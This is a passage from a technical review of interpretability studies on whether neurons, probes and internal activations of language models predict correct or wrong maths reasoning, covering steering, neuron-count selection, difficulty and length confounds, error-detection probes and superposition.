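| No steering, and no "Let's think step by step" in the prompt | 7 | 11 |
| AdaRAS, and no "Let's think step by step" in the prompt | 10 | 11 |

Removing one stock phrase from the prompt changed the unsteered score by four problems on one test and by two in the opposite direction on the other. A gain of three problems is therefore within the range of changes unrelated to finding the right neurons. The evidence that the sign rule matters is a difference of only two problems on each test.

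The results above all use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. With AdaRAS, a newer 4B model solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025 under greedy decoding. When Dong and colleagues instead ran that model four times with random sampling, AdaRAS raised the number of correct answers only from 56 to 57 in 92 attempts on AIME 2024, and from 66 to 67 in 88 attempts on AIME 2025.

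Larger tests suggest a small benefit. The steered 1.7B model solved eight more of 150 other AIME problems, eight more of 500 MATH problems and ten more of the 1,319 in GSM8K. With neurons chosen on AIME, it also solved 120 of 149 Python programming problems instead of 115, so their effect isn't specific to mathematics.

In one of the study's examples, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola. The unsteered model's solution let a length shrink to zero and reached 80, while the steered model's solution took into account that the curve rules this out and reached 480. Dong and colleagues suggest that the steering carries a signal about satisfying constraints. But AdaRAS adds the same numbers at every token, whether the model is checking a constraint or copying out the question, so the changed answer doesn't show that the neurons normally become active when a constraint needs checking.

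### Correct solutions draw on fewer different neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, counted how many different neurons a solution activates. They call a neuron activated at a token if it is among the 500 that contribute most to the token the model writes there. They calculate the contribution as

$$c_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_y),$$

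where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the neuron's value vector and $\mathbf{e}_y$ is the output embedding of the written token. This formula leaves out $x_{\text{in}}$, the other half of a gated neuron's activation, so it can have a different size and even a different sign from the neuron's real effect on that token.

Every token activates 500 neurons by definition, so a solution that activates fewer distinct neurons reuses the same ones more often rather than being less active. Over 32 tokens, the count could range from 500, if every token activated the same set, to 16,000, if no neuron appeared twice. The set depends on the token written, so the count probably rises with the variety of the text, and it can only grow as the solution gets longer.

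A 4B Qwen3 model wrote 64 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. The correct solutions activated substantially fewer different neurons, and those neurons overlapped more with the ones activated by other solutions to the same problem. Chen and colleagues used these patterns to choose one solution out of the 64. One rule picks the solution that activated the fewest neurons. Another picks the solution most similar to its nearest neighbors, where similarity is the number of neurons two solutions share divided by the number that appear in either. They call this family of methods Neuron Agreement Decoding.

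The usual way to choose is by majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. The table gives the number of problems solved out of the 60 in AIME 2024 and 2025 combined.

| Model | Average over 64 solutions | Majority vote | Most similar to neighbors | Fewest neurons | Fewest neurons in the first 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 44.8 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 47 | 47 | 45 | 46 |
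| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 31.0 | 40 | 33 | 37 | 37 |

All the neuron rules beat the average solution. They come close to majority voting for the first two models, but solve three to seven fewer problems than it does for the third. The similarity rule may partly act as a majority vote, because solutions that reach the same answer usually share many numbers and words. Since the activated neurons depend on the words written, these solutions would also activate many of the same neurons.

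On programming tasks, the pattern weakens or reverses, so a low neuron count isn't a general sign of correctness. Choosing the program generated with the fewest active neurons did worse than the average program in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, and choosing the one with the most sometimes did better. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because programming allows more valid approaches and draws on wider knowledge of languages and libraries. A later method, *NEX* (2026), tracks how quickly new neurons activate in each stretch of 32 tokens rather than the total count.

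### Harder problems

Difficulty alone can make a neuron appear to respond to correctness. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on every solution to an easy problem and 1 on every solution to a hard one, whether the solution is right or wrong. If the model gets nine out of ten solutions right on the easy problem and one out of ten on the hard one, the neuron averages 1.9 over the right solutions and 1.1 over the wrong ones. This ratio of 1.73 would easily pass the threshold that Tang and colleagues used. They sampled several solutions per problem, but took one average over all the good solutions and another over all the bad ones, without pairing them by problem.

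*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) calculates AUROC for the same nine-and-one arrangement. A score that is 1 for every solution to the first problem and 0 for every solution to the second has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 solutions, but 0.5 within each problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) proves that if a study has only one solution per problem, difficulty alone could produce any AUROC it reports.

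A model's activations contain information about a question's difficulty before the model writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the vectors for questions it went on to answer correctly and those for questions it got wrong, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and they scored each new question by how far its vector extends in that direction.

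Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used trivia questions to find the direction, which then gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on other trivia questions and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". It was nearly useless on GSM8K, where AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.60. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" scored among the lowest along the direction, so they suggest that it also reflects confidence.

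Success at mathematics can be predicted from the question to some extent, despite the failure on GSM8K. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on whether models solved maths problems. The probes used activations from before the first written token and had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. The activations therefore contained information about success, but apparently not along the direction that worked for trivia.

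The forecast became less reliable when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information had changed to a form that was harder to decode with a simple probe.

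The AdaRAS gate also forecasts whether the model will fail. It reads 256 selected activations from the prompt alone, so it cannot be detecting an error the model has already made. Its AUROC on AIME is 0.83, higher than the 0.76 that Dong and colleagues got from activations at the end of the reasoning. The two tests aren't equivalent, because the gate was tested across different problems and can use their difficulty, while the other probe used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem.

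On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy tends to be lower on questions that activate more distinct neurons, and interpreted this as a sign that those questions are harder for the model.

Sorting problems by difficulty helps somewhat. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that its correctness probes were about equally accurate at all five levels of MATH, so they don't succeed only by telling easy levels from hard ones. But problems within a level still vary, and levels set by people may not match how hard the problems are for a particular model. Comparing solutions to the same problem is much better, because a score that depends only on the question is then the same for every solution and can do no better than 0.5. The AdaRAS pairs have this design. Chen and colleagues also choose among 64 solutions to the same problem,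 so difficulty cannot explain why their rule picks a better solution than average.

### Longer solutions

Wrong solutions are often longer than right ones to the same problem, so comparing solutions to the same problem doesn't remove the effect of length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) generated ten solutions to each of 150 maths problems with two small reasoning models. On problems with both right and wrong solutions, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. But *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that very short solutions can also be less accurate than moderately long ones.

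A longer ending can change a neuron's average activation even if nothing differs before it. Suppose a correct solution has 1,000 tokens, and a neuron averages 0.5 over them. A wrong solution has 1,000 tokens of the same kind of text, followed by 1,000 tokens of rechecking, where the neuron averages −0.7. The neuron's average over the whole wrong solution is −0.1, so it would pass the AdaRAS sign rule. But it would be responding to rechecking, which a correct solution can also contain.

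The ratio that Tang and colleagues use could also be sensitive to length because of how it is calculated. Their algorithm takes an "average L2 norm" over a solution's tokens, but they don't give the formula. An L2 norm is the square root of a sum of squares. If the software divides that root by the number of tokens, a neuron with an activation of 1 at every token has a strength of 0.1 over 100 tokens and 0.05 over 400. Longer bad solutions would then raise every neuron's ratio. If the software instead averages the squares and then takes the root, the strength is 1 at both lengths and this effect doesn't occur.

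Chen and colleagues partly control for length by comparing correct and incorrect solutions after the same number of tokens. The correct ones still activated fewer distinct neurons, so total length doesn't fully explain the difference. But after 5,000 tokens, a correct solution may be checking its answer while an incorrect one is still looking for a method, and the comparison no longer includes the shortest solutions.

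Correcting for length can even reverse a finding. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly a model's internal state moves from the start of a solution to the end. Harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths, but longer paths are automatically less direct by this measure. After the correction, harder problems had more direct paths.

### Changes of plan and opening words

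Chen and colleagues think wrong solutions activate more neurons because those solutions keep switching strategy. Other studies, which examined the text of solutions, support this. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted words that signal a return to an earlier point and found fewer of them in correct solutions. In almost all cases, this held even among solutions of similar length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, across ten models, the share of steps belonging to abandoned attempts predicted correctness better than length did.

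Each new attempt brings new vocabulary and calculations, so it would probably add neurons to the count. This would connect the count only loosely to the quality of the reasoning. A solution that reaches the right answer by two sound methods would also have a high count, while one with a single early mistake, stated confidently, could have a low count.

Repeated changes of plan can't explain why the rule works after only 32 tokens. In this test, the software started 64 solutions, stopped them all at token 32, and let the model finish only the one with the fewest active neurons. This used about 98% fewer tokens than finishing all 64, and it solved three to six more AIME problems than the average solution. Some of that gain may be luck, since each result depends on one choice per problem, but all three models showed a gain.

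By token 32, a solution has often barely begun. In one reasoning model's solution to a geometry problem, about the first 20 tokens introduce and restate the problem, with no calculation that could be wrong. A few solutions may already contain a bad choice of method by token 32, but in most cases the neurons can't be responding to an error.

A neuron count over 32 tokens could reflect a style of opening that tends to lead to shorter, more direct solutions. On GSM8K, *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that solutions starting with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer on average than those starting with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced the model to start with each word, so the first token affects what follows. To test whether the neuron count reflects opening style, one could compare only solutions with the same first few words, or check whether a classifier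 given the 32 tokens as plain text selects solutions equally well.

A good opening may also contain a good first idea. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first reasoning step points to the wrong answer, the final answer is likely to be wrong too. But this finding is about the content of the first step, not neuron activity, and a first step is usually longer than 32 tokens.

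### Uncertainty and the end of reasoning

Chen and colleagues found that the number of different neurons activated in stretches of the AIME solutions rises with the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They argue that the sets of neurons contain more information than entropy does, because solutions with similar entropy can have quite different sets. That may be true, but the fewest-neurons rule uses only the size of each set, which could largely be a measure of uncertainty.

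*From Stories to Features* (2026) plotted the activity of learned features linked to uncertainty as Qwen3 8B worked through 500 maths problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. These features are directions across many neurons. Correct and incorrect solutions started at similar levels, but the correct ones stayed less uncertain and shifted sharply toward confidence near the end, while the incorrect ones did not shift this way. A neuron that tracks uncertainty would still miss confident mistakes and respond to hesitant but sound passages.

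Some neurons are tied to the end of reasoning and could produce a similar contrast. In *NEAT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for these neurons using 20 problems from the MATH training set. For each solution, they ranked neurons by how much they raised the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. They kept neurons that ranked in the top 300 for at least 60% of the solutions and were active mainly in the later part. They measured how late a neuron was active by averaging the token positions, weighted by its activation at each. The cutoff was 0.6 out of 1, and a neuron active only in the last fifth of a solution would score about 0.9.

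While the model solves a new problem, NEAT compares these neurons' activations with their typical pattern at the end of reasoning. It ends the reasoning if the match is strong, and if the match is moderate, it lets the model continue but blocks words such as "Wait" and "However". On a problem about two perpendicular lines, NEAT stopped the model at 1,358 tokens, after the model had found and checked the answer of 90 degrees. Without NEAT, the model went on to 2,198 tokens and gave the same answer.

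Across six models, NEAT reduced the number of tokens by 22% to 28% with little change in accuracy. One 7B model scored 92.2% on MATH-500 with or without it. When Liu and colleagues used random neurons instead, the model stopped too early and its accuracy fell to 77.8%. The chosen neurons therefore carry information about when the reasoning is finished.

These neurons don't represent whether the answer is right, since the method selects them without checking the solutions for correctness. But a wrong solution that keeps starting again, or runs out of tokens, never reaches a proper ending. A neuron tied to finishing could therefore have a different average activation in right and wrong solutions, and a search like the one used for AdaRAS could select it as "reasoning-critical".

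The selected neurons may not be unusual either. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which studied factual errors, found that careful selection helps when a classifier uses very few neurons, but a few hundred random neurons recover much of the same signal. If the same is true of mathematical correctness, many neurons each differ slightly in activity between correct and incorrect solutions, and the selected ones are only the most convenient to read.

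*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tests several of these explanations together, though on the residual stream instead of neurons. It studies a 2.6B-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. On logic puzzles, a probe applied to the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities of the written tokens gave an AUROC of 0.515, so confidence measured this way can't account for the probe's result.

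Question difficulty accounted for part of the probe's ability to predict correctness. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe. But in a test of 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong solution to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A language model that Kirin trained to read only the text of the solution's opening did about as well, so much of the early signal is present in the text. The same comparison on GSM8K was inconclusive because the model solved about 95% of the problems, leaving few wrong solutions to compare.

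## Can activity inside the model show the step where a solution goes wrong?

Researchers can use activity inside a model to identify wrong steps with better than chance accuracy, and the evidence is strongest for simple sums. Averages over whole solutions can't show which step is wrong, so researchers label individual steps as right or wrong and read the model's state at known tokens. Almost all of these studies use the residual stream, attention heads or learned features, and very few look at single neurons.

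### Where a solution goes wrong

A model may write a false line, correct it, and then fail later for another reason, so the first false line may not be where the solution goes wrong. For long solutions by Qwen3 4B and 8B, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) looks instead for the step after which the solution can no longer recover. One way to estimate this is to restart the model many times from the same point and count how often it still reaches the right answer.

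A probe can also predict that a solution will fail without showing where. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on a model's internal state, which combines many neurons. The state at the first step alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840), and the state at the last step did no better, at 0.754. If the probes were detecting errors as they happened, the later state should predict better, because more errors would have happened by then. The probes may therefore be detecting something present from the start, such as the problem's difficulty.

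In Qwen2.5 3B, the gap between the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions was largest at the first step. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the solution went on, which fits better with errors building up.

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) tries to find the first wrong step directly. It scores each step by the geometry of the model's internal state, again not by single neurons, and flags the first step whose score crosses a threshold. In a simplified projection of these states, 83.9% of first errors fell outside the one-standard-deviation range of the correct steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the correct steps form a bell-shaped cloud, 32% of them would also fall outside that range in one dimension, and 61% in two. The steps after the first error overlapped more with the correct steps than the first errors did, so the unusual state seems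 to occur mainly at the error itself rather than throughout a wrong solution.

### Two probes that disagree

The clearest step-level evidence comes from addition. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) read the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, at the equals sign of sums such as 327 + 471. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token is the hundreds digit of the answer. The model got 3,329 of about 320,000 sums wrong, and all but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit.

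They trained one probe to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the digit it should write. One successful design takes the dot product of the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ with two learned vectors, treats the results as a point on a plane, and converts the point's angle into a digit:

$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{x},\ \mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

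The ten digits then lie around a circle like the hours on a clock, 36 degrees apart. The right answer to 327 + 471 is 798, so for the hundreds digit the truth probe should output an angle near 252 degrees, which means 7. If the model is about to write 698, the output probe should output an angle near 216 degrees, which means 6. When the two probes give different digits, the detector flags an error.

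Both kinds of probe were more than 90% accurate in the model's last layers. Most of the error detectors, whether built from these probes or trained directly on correctness, were also more than 90% accurate on a test set where guessing would give 50%. Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, gave similar results.

The truth probe might be doing the addition itself. To check, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers being added, which they did at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes could read the right answer only in much later layers. A probe that could add should have succeeded at layer 5 too, so they conclude that the later layers probably hold partial, noisy information about the right answer. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a small probe might be able to add numbers as a late layer represents them but not as an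 early layer does.

They then studied written solutions to GSM8K problems that need only addition, with new three-digit numbers. In one problem, Sarah has four kinds of flour weighing 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds, and Gemma gave the total as 2,745 instead of 2,645. The model had to write each step as an equation in a fixed format. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate.

The choice of steps could have helped the detectors. The researchers took the first wrong equation from each solution, or the first equation if all were right. Correct examples therefore always came from the start of a solution, while errors could come later, so a detector could learn something from position alone. But detectors trained only on bare sums, which couldn't teach them where errors occur in a solution, were still about 85% accurate on the same written steps. When the model was free to write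 its steps in ordinary language, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%.

Accuracy on a balanced test also overstates how useful a detector would be. Gemma got 94.1% of its correctly formatted steps right. Suppose a detector is 85% accurate on both right and wrong steps. In 1,000 steps, it would flag about 50 of the 59 errors, but also about 141 of the 941 correct steps, so nearly three in four flagged steps would be correct.

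A model may be unable to fix an error even after a detector finds it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan tested a detector on 685 steps. It flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong. They then prompted the model to redo each flagged step. The best prompts corrected 21 of the 178 errors and left the 22 correct steps among those flagged unchanged.

All these readings come from just before the model writes the result, so they predict a wrong digit and can't be a response to it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, report a similar result for a small GPT-2-style model trained from scratch on synthetic word problems. Probes on its internal state could predict some mistakes before the model wrote its answer, so random token sampling did not cause those mistakes.

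In the two-probe design, the comparison also happens outside the model. The residual stream can contain information about both 6 and 7 without the model comparing them, so the detector's success doesn't imply that any neuron responds to the mismatch.

### Errors that the model repeats

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters read a short solution and predict whether it was "valid" or "invalid". They used an approximate form of activation patching to look for the connections that most affected this prediction. The important parts included a set of attention heads, which compare tokens at different positions. The study doesn't identify any MLP neurons that mark errors.

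Each solution gave a result and then used it in a final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." On average, head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5 1.5B attended strongly between matching digits of the result and the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues call it a consistency head and found similar heads in all four models.

| Result in the equation | Final answer | Is the solution right? | Do the numbers match? |
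|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 13 apples | yes | yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 apples | no | no |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 apples | no | no |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 apples | no | yes |

A head that checks only whether the numbers match can't separate the first row from the last. The models also had trouble telling them apart. They were tested on pairs of one right and one wrong solution, and had to classify both correctly to get a pair right. Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 60% of pairs right when the error appeared in only one of the two places, but only 12.39% when it appeared in both, because it classified most of the wrong solutions as valid. Copying the activations of six consistency heads from a prompt with mismatched numbers into one with a repeated error changed these classifications, so the heads affect the model's judgment.

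The models failed even though all four could complete the equation correctly every time. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to the order of the layers. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher ones. Each layer of a transformer receives information only from the layers below it, including when it attends to earlier tokens. A head in layer 12 therefore can't compare a written 16 with a 13 that the model works out in a later layer.

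They tested this explanation by taking the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the result and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. This gave the early layers access to the calculation done in later layers. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points and did not drop markedly on solutions where only the equation was wrong.

This limitation matters for worked solutions because a model usually carries its own mistakes forward. After writing 5 + 8 = 16, it will probably use 16 in the next line, and the two numbers will match. A consistency signal could therefore miss many of the model's own errors, even if it responds clearly to numbers altered for a test. The experiments covered only sums of two single-digit numbers, and larger models may detect errors differently.

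### Errors in the computational graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used the pattern of a model's calculations to look for errors in its reasoning. They replaced each MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the block using only a few active features at a time. These features are related to sparse autoencoder features and are not the model's original neurons.

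For each step of a solution, the software traces which tokens and features influenced the model's output, and how strongly. It represents these influences in an attribution graph, where features are points and influences are lines between them. A classifier then predicts whether the step is correct, based on properties of the graph such as the number of active features, their activations and how densely they connect.

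The table gives AUROCs for three kinds of problem. The output-score column shows the best simple measure based on the model's output scores, such as the probability of its top token.

| Problems | Graph classifier | Graph classifier trained on another task (best result) | Best output score | Best probe on the step's average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
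| True/false logic | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The classifier works well on arithmetic expressions, but much less well on word problems. To catch 95% of the errors in GSM8K, it would also have to flag about 80% of the correct steps. A classifier trained on one task works poorly on the others, so it doesn't seem to detect a general sign of bad reasoning. A classifier trained on all three tasks does about as well on GSM8K as one trained on GSM8K alone.

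Ordinary probes were almost useless in Zhao and colleagues' study, although Sun, Stolfo and Sachan found them highly accurate. Much of the difference may come from which tokens the probes used. Zhao and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a step, while Sun, Stolfo and Sachan read it at the equals sign, where the model is working out the answer. Averaging could hide a signal that lasts for only one token. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the models and problems also differed.

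The graph classifier doesn't rely mainly on the language model's low confidence to detect errors. Removing the group of inputs that includes the output's probability and entropy lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.90.

In one case, Zhao and colleagues corrected an error in solving $7 \times ((5 + 9) + 7)$ by changing a single feature. The model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied too early, giving 7 × 14 = 98 and a final answer of 105. The classifier flagged the second step, and the graph for that step contained a highly active feature in the last layer, number 91814, associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model instead wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

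This shows that one feature can decide a step, but not that the feature marks errors. Feature 91814 seems to promote multiplication, which was wrong at the second step and right at the third. Because it is in the last layer, it affects only the choice of the next token. Zeroing it probably changed a close choice from "Multiply" to "Add". Zhao and colleagues also corrected an error by amplifying a feature that was too weak, and they describe both corrections as a proof of concept.

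### A readable signal that doesn't steer the model

If a direction in the model's activations reflects correctness, pushing the activations along it might produce more correct solutions. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a number puzzle called ChainSearch. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters from scratch so that they could test many positions and parts of the model. They studied directions in attention heads, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but not single neurons.

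In the puzzle, the model combines numbers to reach a target, and it can go back if it gets stuck. A simplified version might have the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 20. Adding 2 and 3 gives 5, and 5 × 4 = 20. Multiplying 2 and 3 gives 6, which can't be combined with 4 to make 20. Both calculations are correct, but the label records whether a move helps solve the puzzle, not whether its arithmetic is right.

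Early in the search, linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The late figure is less impressive than the early ones because the model has often written by then whether it reached the target.

Steering did not reliably help. Nwadike and colleagues tried steering with the probe's direction, the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect cases, and a direction optimized to make correct answers more likely. The table shows some results for attention heads on 256 test problems.

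| Direction | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Optimized for correct answers | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, applied to all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Disturbing the model slightly at random would probably produce changes this small and mixed. Steering at more points changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. A direction can reflect the result of a calculation without controlling the calculation.

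Some of the labels may also be wrong. An example in the study treats 6 × 75 = 450 as a dead end when the target is 425 and the remaining numbers are 3, 10, 10 and 50, but 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 425. If the automatic labels contain the same mistake, the target can still be reached from some steps labeled as dead ends. This would affect the directions based on reachability, but not those based on whether the final answer was right.

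### Error, surprise and low confidence

A signal that rises at wrong steps may reflect uncertainty instead of error, and the two don't always go together.

The uncertainty directions in *From Stories to Features* illustrate the problem. The researchers found them by having language models write pairs of stories with opposite themes, then subtracting the average activations for one theme from those for the other. In Qwen3 8B's wrong solutions, activations along these directions continued to indicate uncertainty to the end. Wrong solutions also scored higher on "honest admission of not knowing", while correct ones scored higher on keeping track of intermediate results.

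These plots can't show where a solution went wrong. The researchers divided every solution into 50 equal parts and averaged across solutions, which blurs together mistakes made at different points. Persistent uncertainty could also come from a hard problem, whether or not the model had made a mistake yet. The paper warns that a high reading may come from a related direction and doesn't identify a specific mechanism.

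Some single neurons regulate confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. An entropy neuron has a long value vector whose dot product with every output embedding is close to zero, so it has very little direct effect on the logits. It acts through the final layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A larger activation makes the residual stream longer, so the division shrinks everything else in it, including the parts that determine the logits.

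Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 4 and 2, so the first has a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron becomes active enough to halve both logits, the first token's probability falls to 73%. It is still the more likely token, but the model is less confident in it. The neuron's vocabulary projection wouldn't show this role, because the neuron doesn't promote any particular token.

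Such a neuron can be active right beside an error without responding to it. In one example, GPT-2 processed a web page that misspelt "mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After the token "Mes", the model confidently predicted "otherapy", which was wrong because of the misspelling. Neuron 2378 in layer 11 was active at "Mes" and reduced the loss from this bad prediction. A trace would show its activity next to the misspelling, but the model had not yet processed the misspelt part.

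The same neuron is involved when the model is confident for good reason. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model predicted the copy much more confidently than the original. When they capped neuron 2378 at its average activation on the original, the entropy of the model's predictions on the copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence on text it could predict well. A maths solution that keeps restating the question might activate a neuron like this more often, even if every line were correct. Nobody appears to have tested entropy neurons on right and wrong steps of worked solutions.

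The same study describes "token frequency neurons", which shift the model's predicted probabilities toward or away from each token's overall frequency. These neurons also change the model's confidence, so their activity could be mistaken for an error signal in the same way.

A model's internal activity can contain information about its answer beyond its confidence in the original prediction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 general-knowledge questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was right. The model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. The probabilities of the answer tokens did not help predict which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.48). The model's stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe on the residual stream at the line break just after the answer reached at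 least 0.89.

Because the line break comes after the answer, this signal can be a response to what the model wrote, unlike a reading at an equals sign. The signal also has some effect on the model's judgment. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer tokens, the model lost nearly all its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability.

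However, the main probe predicted whether the model would call its answer wrong, not whether the answer was wrong. The experiments also used factual questions and sentence comparisons, not maths. Removing the signal at the line break alone made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information. If error signals in maths are duplicated in this way, removing a neuron that carries a real signal could have no effect.

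### Has anyone found an error neuron?

No published study appears to have isolated a single neuron that marks wrong steps in a written maths solution. The closest candidates are neurons such as neuron 3028 in layer 27 of Qwen3 1.7B, which Dong and colleagues found to be more active in correct solutions. But that difference is an average over whole solutions, so it doesn't show which step is wrong.

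If a wrong sum comes from a small shortfall spread over many neurons, as the results of Nikankin and colleagues suggest, the model may have no single neuron that responds to the mistake. The graph classifier also transferred poorly, which makes a neuron that responds to every kind of mistake seem unlikely. A neuron could still respond to one narrow kind, such as a wrong hundreds digit. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan used labelled sums that would be a good place to look for one, but they read the whole residual stream and did not rank individual neurons.

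## Is the single neuron the right thing to look at?

The search for an error neuron may have failed because models don't represent "this step is wrong" in any one neuron. Many researchers think that a language model spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. A single neuron's trace would then mix several signals, and some concepts wouldn't show up clearly in any trace. Other researchers have recently found that individual neurons are more useful than this view suggests.

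### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across several neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts: subtraction, French text and street addresses. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other in a two-neuron layer, but the network can give each concept its own direction by setting the three 120 degrees apart.

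| What the text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| French | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| A street address | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| Subtraction, in French | 0.50 | 0.87 |

A later layer can read each concept by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's direction. When the text contains only subtraction, subtraction scores 1 and the other two score −0.5. If the later layer replaces negative scores with zero, it reads all three concepts correctly. When the text contains both subtraction and French, each scores 0.5 instead of 1, a kind of error called interference. If all three concepts occur at once, the activations cancel to zero and the later layer can't detect any of them.

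The arrangement works well if the concepts are rare. If each occurs independently on one token in 100, only about 1% of the tokens with any of these concepts have more than one.

On English maths problems, neuron 1 would seem to respond only to subtraction. But its activation is −0.5 for both French and addresses, so we can't tell them apart from its trace. An activation of 0.5 could mean either a weak sign of subtraction or a clear case of subtraction in French. We need the activations of both neurons to distinguish these cases.

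Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks trained on artificial data can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

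A mixed neuron doesn't by itself prove superposition. A network could represent two concepts in two neurons as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts and the two directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

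### Squeezing a layer of clean neurons

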